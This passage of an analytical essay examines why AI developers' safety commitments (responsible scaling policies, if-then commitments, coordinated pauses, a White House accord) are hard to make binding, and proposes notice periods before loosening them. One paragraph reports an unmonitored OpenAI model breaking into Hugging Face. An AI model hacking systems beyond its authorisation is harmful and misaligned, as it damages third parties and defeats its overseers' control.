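3 − 2.5 = +0.5

The developer could sincerely say before the run that it would never release such a model, then release it a year later without having changed its mind about the money or the harm. By then the payoff is also weeks away instead of years, which makes it harder to give up.

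Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it will later prefer to abandon it, even though they have learned nothing new. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that such a plan can fail when people expect the government to abandon it. In one example, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, protecting the houses becomes the best policy. People who expect this build there despite the announcement. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) gave tax rates and monetary policy as examples of the decisions they studied.

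A developer's promise has the same weakness, because the developer gets much of the benefit before anyone tests the promise. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Suppose such a promise is worth $500 million in recruits and goodwill, and the developer's model has a 40% chance of turning out to be dangerous.

| Plan | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Expected value |
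|---|---|---|
| Make no promise and release the model whatever the tests find | −1 + 3 − 0.4 × 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Promise not to release a dangerous model, and keep the promise | −1 + 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 | 1.3 |
| Make the same promise and break it | −1 + 0.5 + 3 − 0.4 × 2.5 | 1.5 |

An honest developer would choose the second plan over the first. But after a failed test it already has the $500 million, and release is again worth $500 million more than restraint. If recruits and customers foresee this, they won't believe the promise, and the developer is back to 1.0. It would therefore gain $300 million from a reliable way to bind itself. A penalty of more than $500 million for breaking the promise would be enough.

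In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls his idea that constraining an opponent in bargaining may depend on "the power to bind oneself", and that burning one's bridges can be enough to win. A general who has burned the bridge behind his army can't retreat, so the enemy has to believe he will fight. A promise on a company's own website is less binding, because the company can still edit the page.

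### What makes a promise hold

A promise is more likely to be kept if outsiders can see when its trigger has occurred, and if it specifies the action in advance so that nobody has to negotiate it during an emergency. Breaking the promise must also be worse for whoever made it than keeping it, and they must not be able to rewrite it first. For example, a company that faces a $500 million penalty for breaking its policy will amend the policy instead if there is no penalty for doing so.

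Companies' safety documents mix commitments with other kinds of statement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of building a better system for finding jailbreaks by January 2027, which the company had "moderate confidence" it would meet. Anthropic met the goal nearly three months early, but missing it would not have broken a promise, because it was a target with a forecast rather than a commitment. Safety documents also contain policies, which describe how a company currently makes decisions and may change the next year.

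A threat is a statement of what one will do to somebody else, such as a government's warning that it will stop selling chips to any country that trains models above a certain size. Threats are also hard to believe, because carrying one out usually hurts both sides. But a government hopes never to carry out its threat, whereas a developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model is worthless unless the developer keeps it.

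### If this capability, then these safeguards

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model's release or development if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

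In his main example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't do this shouldn't even keep the model. People who think the capability is decades away expect this commitment to require little more than some tests, so they can agree to it as easily as people who expect the capability next year.

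The difficult part is telling whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would give ordinary people a laboratory and the model and see whether they could produce and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Testers use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or questions about biology. A model that does badly on the questions is probably not a good adviser on weapons, but one that does well might be, so the company has to decide how close the model is to the trigger. Karnofsky suggests acting early to leave a margin for error, but an outsider who thinks the company has left too small a margin will find that hard to prove.

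His example names the action fairly well. Whether it meets the other two conditions depends on who adopts it. In a company's voluntary policy, the penalty for breaking it is mostly embarrassment, and the company can change the wording. Karnofsky saw voluntary policies partly as a way to try out rules that regulators could later enforce.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) extends the idea to several developers. When one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company stops training and deploying the model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research. It notifies the other developers, directly or through a third party, and they do the same. Everyone resumes once they understand the capability and have adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which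 differ mainly in how reliably developers would comply.

| Version | Who finds out about a failed test | Cost of carrying on | Who can drop the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer | Public criticism | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | The developer, which has to tell the others | Possibly a lawsuit; the others may resume too | The developers |
| One auditor for all of them | The auditor | Possibly a lawsuit | The developers, when their contracts end |
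| Law | The developer and probably a regulator | Fines or other penalties | The legislature |

A shared auditor is the best of the three versions that need no new law. It would learn of a failed test without relying on the developer to disclose it, and could tell the other developers. Competitors who agree to stop work may break antitrust law, and Alaga and Schuett think a third party could avoid some of that risk.

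The paper does not specify how dangerous a result has to be or which models count as similar, and a pause could easily fail on either point. When a rival's model fails, a company has a strong incentive to argue that its own is different. Anthropic did roughly this in August 2026, when it cited its own guardrails as a reason not to join OpenAI's pause. It may have been right about the guardrails, but the two companies had not agreed beforehand on who would judge.

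### How the companies' promises changed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closest to a binding promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment". The table lists some of the changes Anthropic and its two main competitors have made since.

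| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating an early ability to copy itself and adapt as a trigger for stronger safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
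| May 2025 | Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from the thieves its next security standard must stop | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation and extends its safety reviews to some internal use | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gives up its promise to pause whatever its rivals do | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
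| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated AI research | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires constant monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning | Stricter |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that the few employees able to steal it added little risk. This is plausible, and Anthropic then applied the rest of the standard, so the promise did constrain it to some extent. But when a company relaxes a rule just before having to follow it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden.

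By February 2026 all three companies had said that their commitments could change in response to what rivals did. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that before making any such adjustment, the company would confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with. Its 2024 framework said that if safeguards weren't ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", and didn't specify which safeguards each threshold required. The next version, in February 2025, said the company's use of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

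Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company no longer promises to pause by itself. If one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

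Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, had argued for the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One commenter on the piece recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether the company benefited from people who acted on its promises. If it did, it had already received the equivalent of the $500 million in the table above. People could have relied on the policy in this way even if Karnofsky is right that the document allowed revisions.

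### A threshold that nobody could see clearly

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to find a trigger that others can observe. The company counts the threshold as met if, for example, AI is plausibly a large part of the reason that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they otherwise would. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. The company said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

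The revision took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as normal. Other outsiders couldn't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster.

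On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that an earlier version of the same filing admitted that the company had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. Anthropic could have waited, but given that history, declaring the threshold met based on a forecast was a sensible precaution. The declaration obliges Anthropic to keep full logs of its critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and submit its findings to outside review. It has to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which is unlikely with OpenAI so close behind.

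Anthropic then slowed down anyway. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and may lengthen the wait. The AI Futures Project's version of this rule would require nine months. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Restraint therefore doesn't always lose a company its investors' support, though a six-week delay is a small test of that.

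A past delay is better evidence of restraint than a promise. The 14-day rule is specific, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check whether the company follows it, but the company can drop it at any time. Anthropic is preparing a fuller policy on the speed of its research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

OpenAI also rewrote its safety rules as a model approached one of their thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that when Astra neared the Critical threshold for hacking in August 2026, the company decided that the framework that set the threshold no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The threshold prompted a pause,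 and several of the new rules are stricter. But OpenAI decided what the threshold required only after it thought a model might have reached that threshold.

### "Morally binding"

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its four points cover internal controls on models, staff with enough authority to oversee them, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

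It also had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies then accepted. By 31 December each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

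The dates are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no date for the audit to finish and doesn't require a company to hold back a model if the auditors find something wrong. A company could meet every deadline and still release whatever it had planned. The accord is more useful as preparation for a later commitment, since an auditor who already knows the company could recognise a trigger much faster than one hired during a crisis.

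An earlier statement by employees of frontier AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was more open about what was missing. The 1,386 employees who signed it in July 2026 included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

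The signatories did not promise to slow down, so the statement isn't a commitment. John Schulman, who signed it, said he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. The request is still sensible, because a promise to stop if others stop is worth little to a company that can't tell whether they have.

### When the promise turns out to be wrong

Some early promises were mistakes. Anthropic originally planned to repeat its full tests after every three months of improvements to a model, and found that this pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also concluded that the early self-copying abilities it had chosen in 2023 as a trigger for safeguards weren't dangerous enough to justify them. If nobody had been able to revise the policy, the company would have spent 2025 following rules that its own safety staff thought wasteful. Such mistakes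 will be more common the longer a promise lasts and the less its makers know when they make it.

Another problem with treaties, Leicht argues, is that governments' priorities change during negotiations. Talks that start with jobs or copyright may end up being about weapons, with different people in charge who don't trust the earlier compromises. He prefers narrow, reactive agreements, and his best example is the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States, China and Russia supported.

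But the Iran deal didn't last, as Leicht admits. The United States left it in 2018 after a change of president. Governments had waited until the danger was clear and their interests aligned, and the agreement still failed once one of them wanted something else. He also warns that leaders negotiating in a crisis can do great harm, as at Versailles in 1919. His argument is a good reason to expect few early treaties and to keep their terms narrow. It applies less to a company's promise or a national law, because neither needs several governments to want the same thing at once.

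### Making promises harder to rewrite

A developer can leave room to correct mistakes without being free to change its rules whenever they become expensive. The simplest way is to let stricter rules take effect immediately and make looser ones wait. Return to the developer with the dangerous model, and suppose that the $3 billion it could earn shrinks by 4% for each month of delay, as rivals catch up. If it has to give five months' notice before relaxing its rule, release is worth:

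3 × 0.96⁵ − 2.5 ≈ −0.05

With a notice period, a company no longer gains anything by changing the rule, even if there is no fine. The period also gives employees, customers and legislators time to object. The Washington Naval Treaty had a similar requirement, and Japan's notice of withdrawal in 1934 left the other navies about two years to prepare.

Anthropic's policy has no such delay. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto over looser rules instead of only consulting it. The Trust could then waive the delay when a rule was plainly mistaken. An outside body would be even more convincing in this role, because a trust inside the company may come to share the company's worries about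 competitors.

California's SB 53 already provides part of this. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In the example, one fine is 500 times too small to change the developer's decision. The law also lets a company change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Requiring notice several months before a company weakens its framework would be a small amendment, and would do more than a moderately larger fine.

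If a legislature made every published promise hard to withdraw, companies might also promise less. They already separate what the law requires from their more ambitious policies. OpenAI (2026) explains in one document how it meets California and European law, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Cautious lawyers would delete the best promises if they became hard to withdraw. The legislature would have to set a minimum that companies couldn't delete, such as a named test and a delay if the model fails it, and leave them free to promise more.

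A notice period also works only if the company can't act first and accept the consequences. If a company releases a hosted model too early, a regulator can order it to withdraw the model. But a company that has promised not to publish a model's weights could publish them in an afternoon, and the release couldn't be undone. To prevent that, somebody outside the company would need to hold one of the keys required to copy the weights off its servers.
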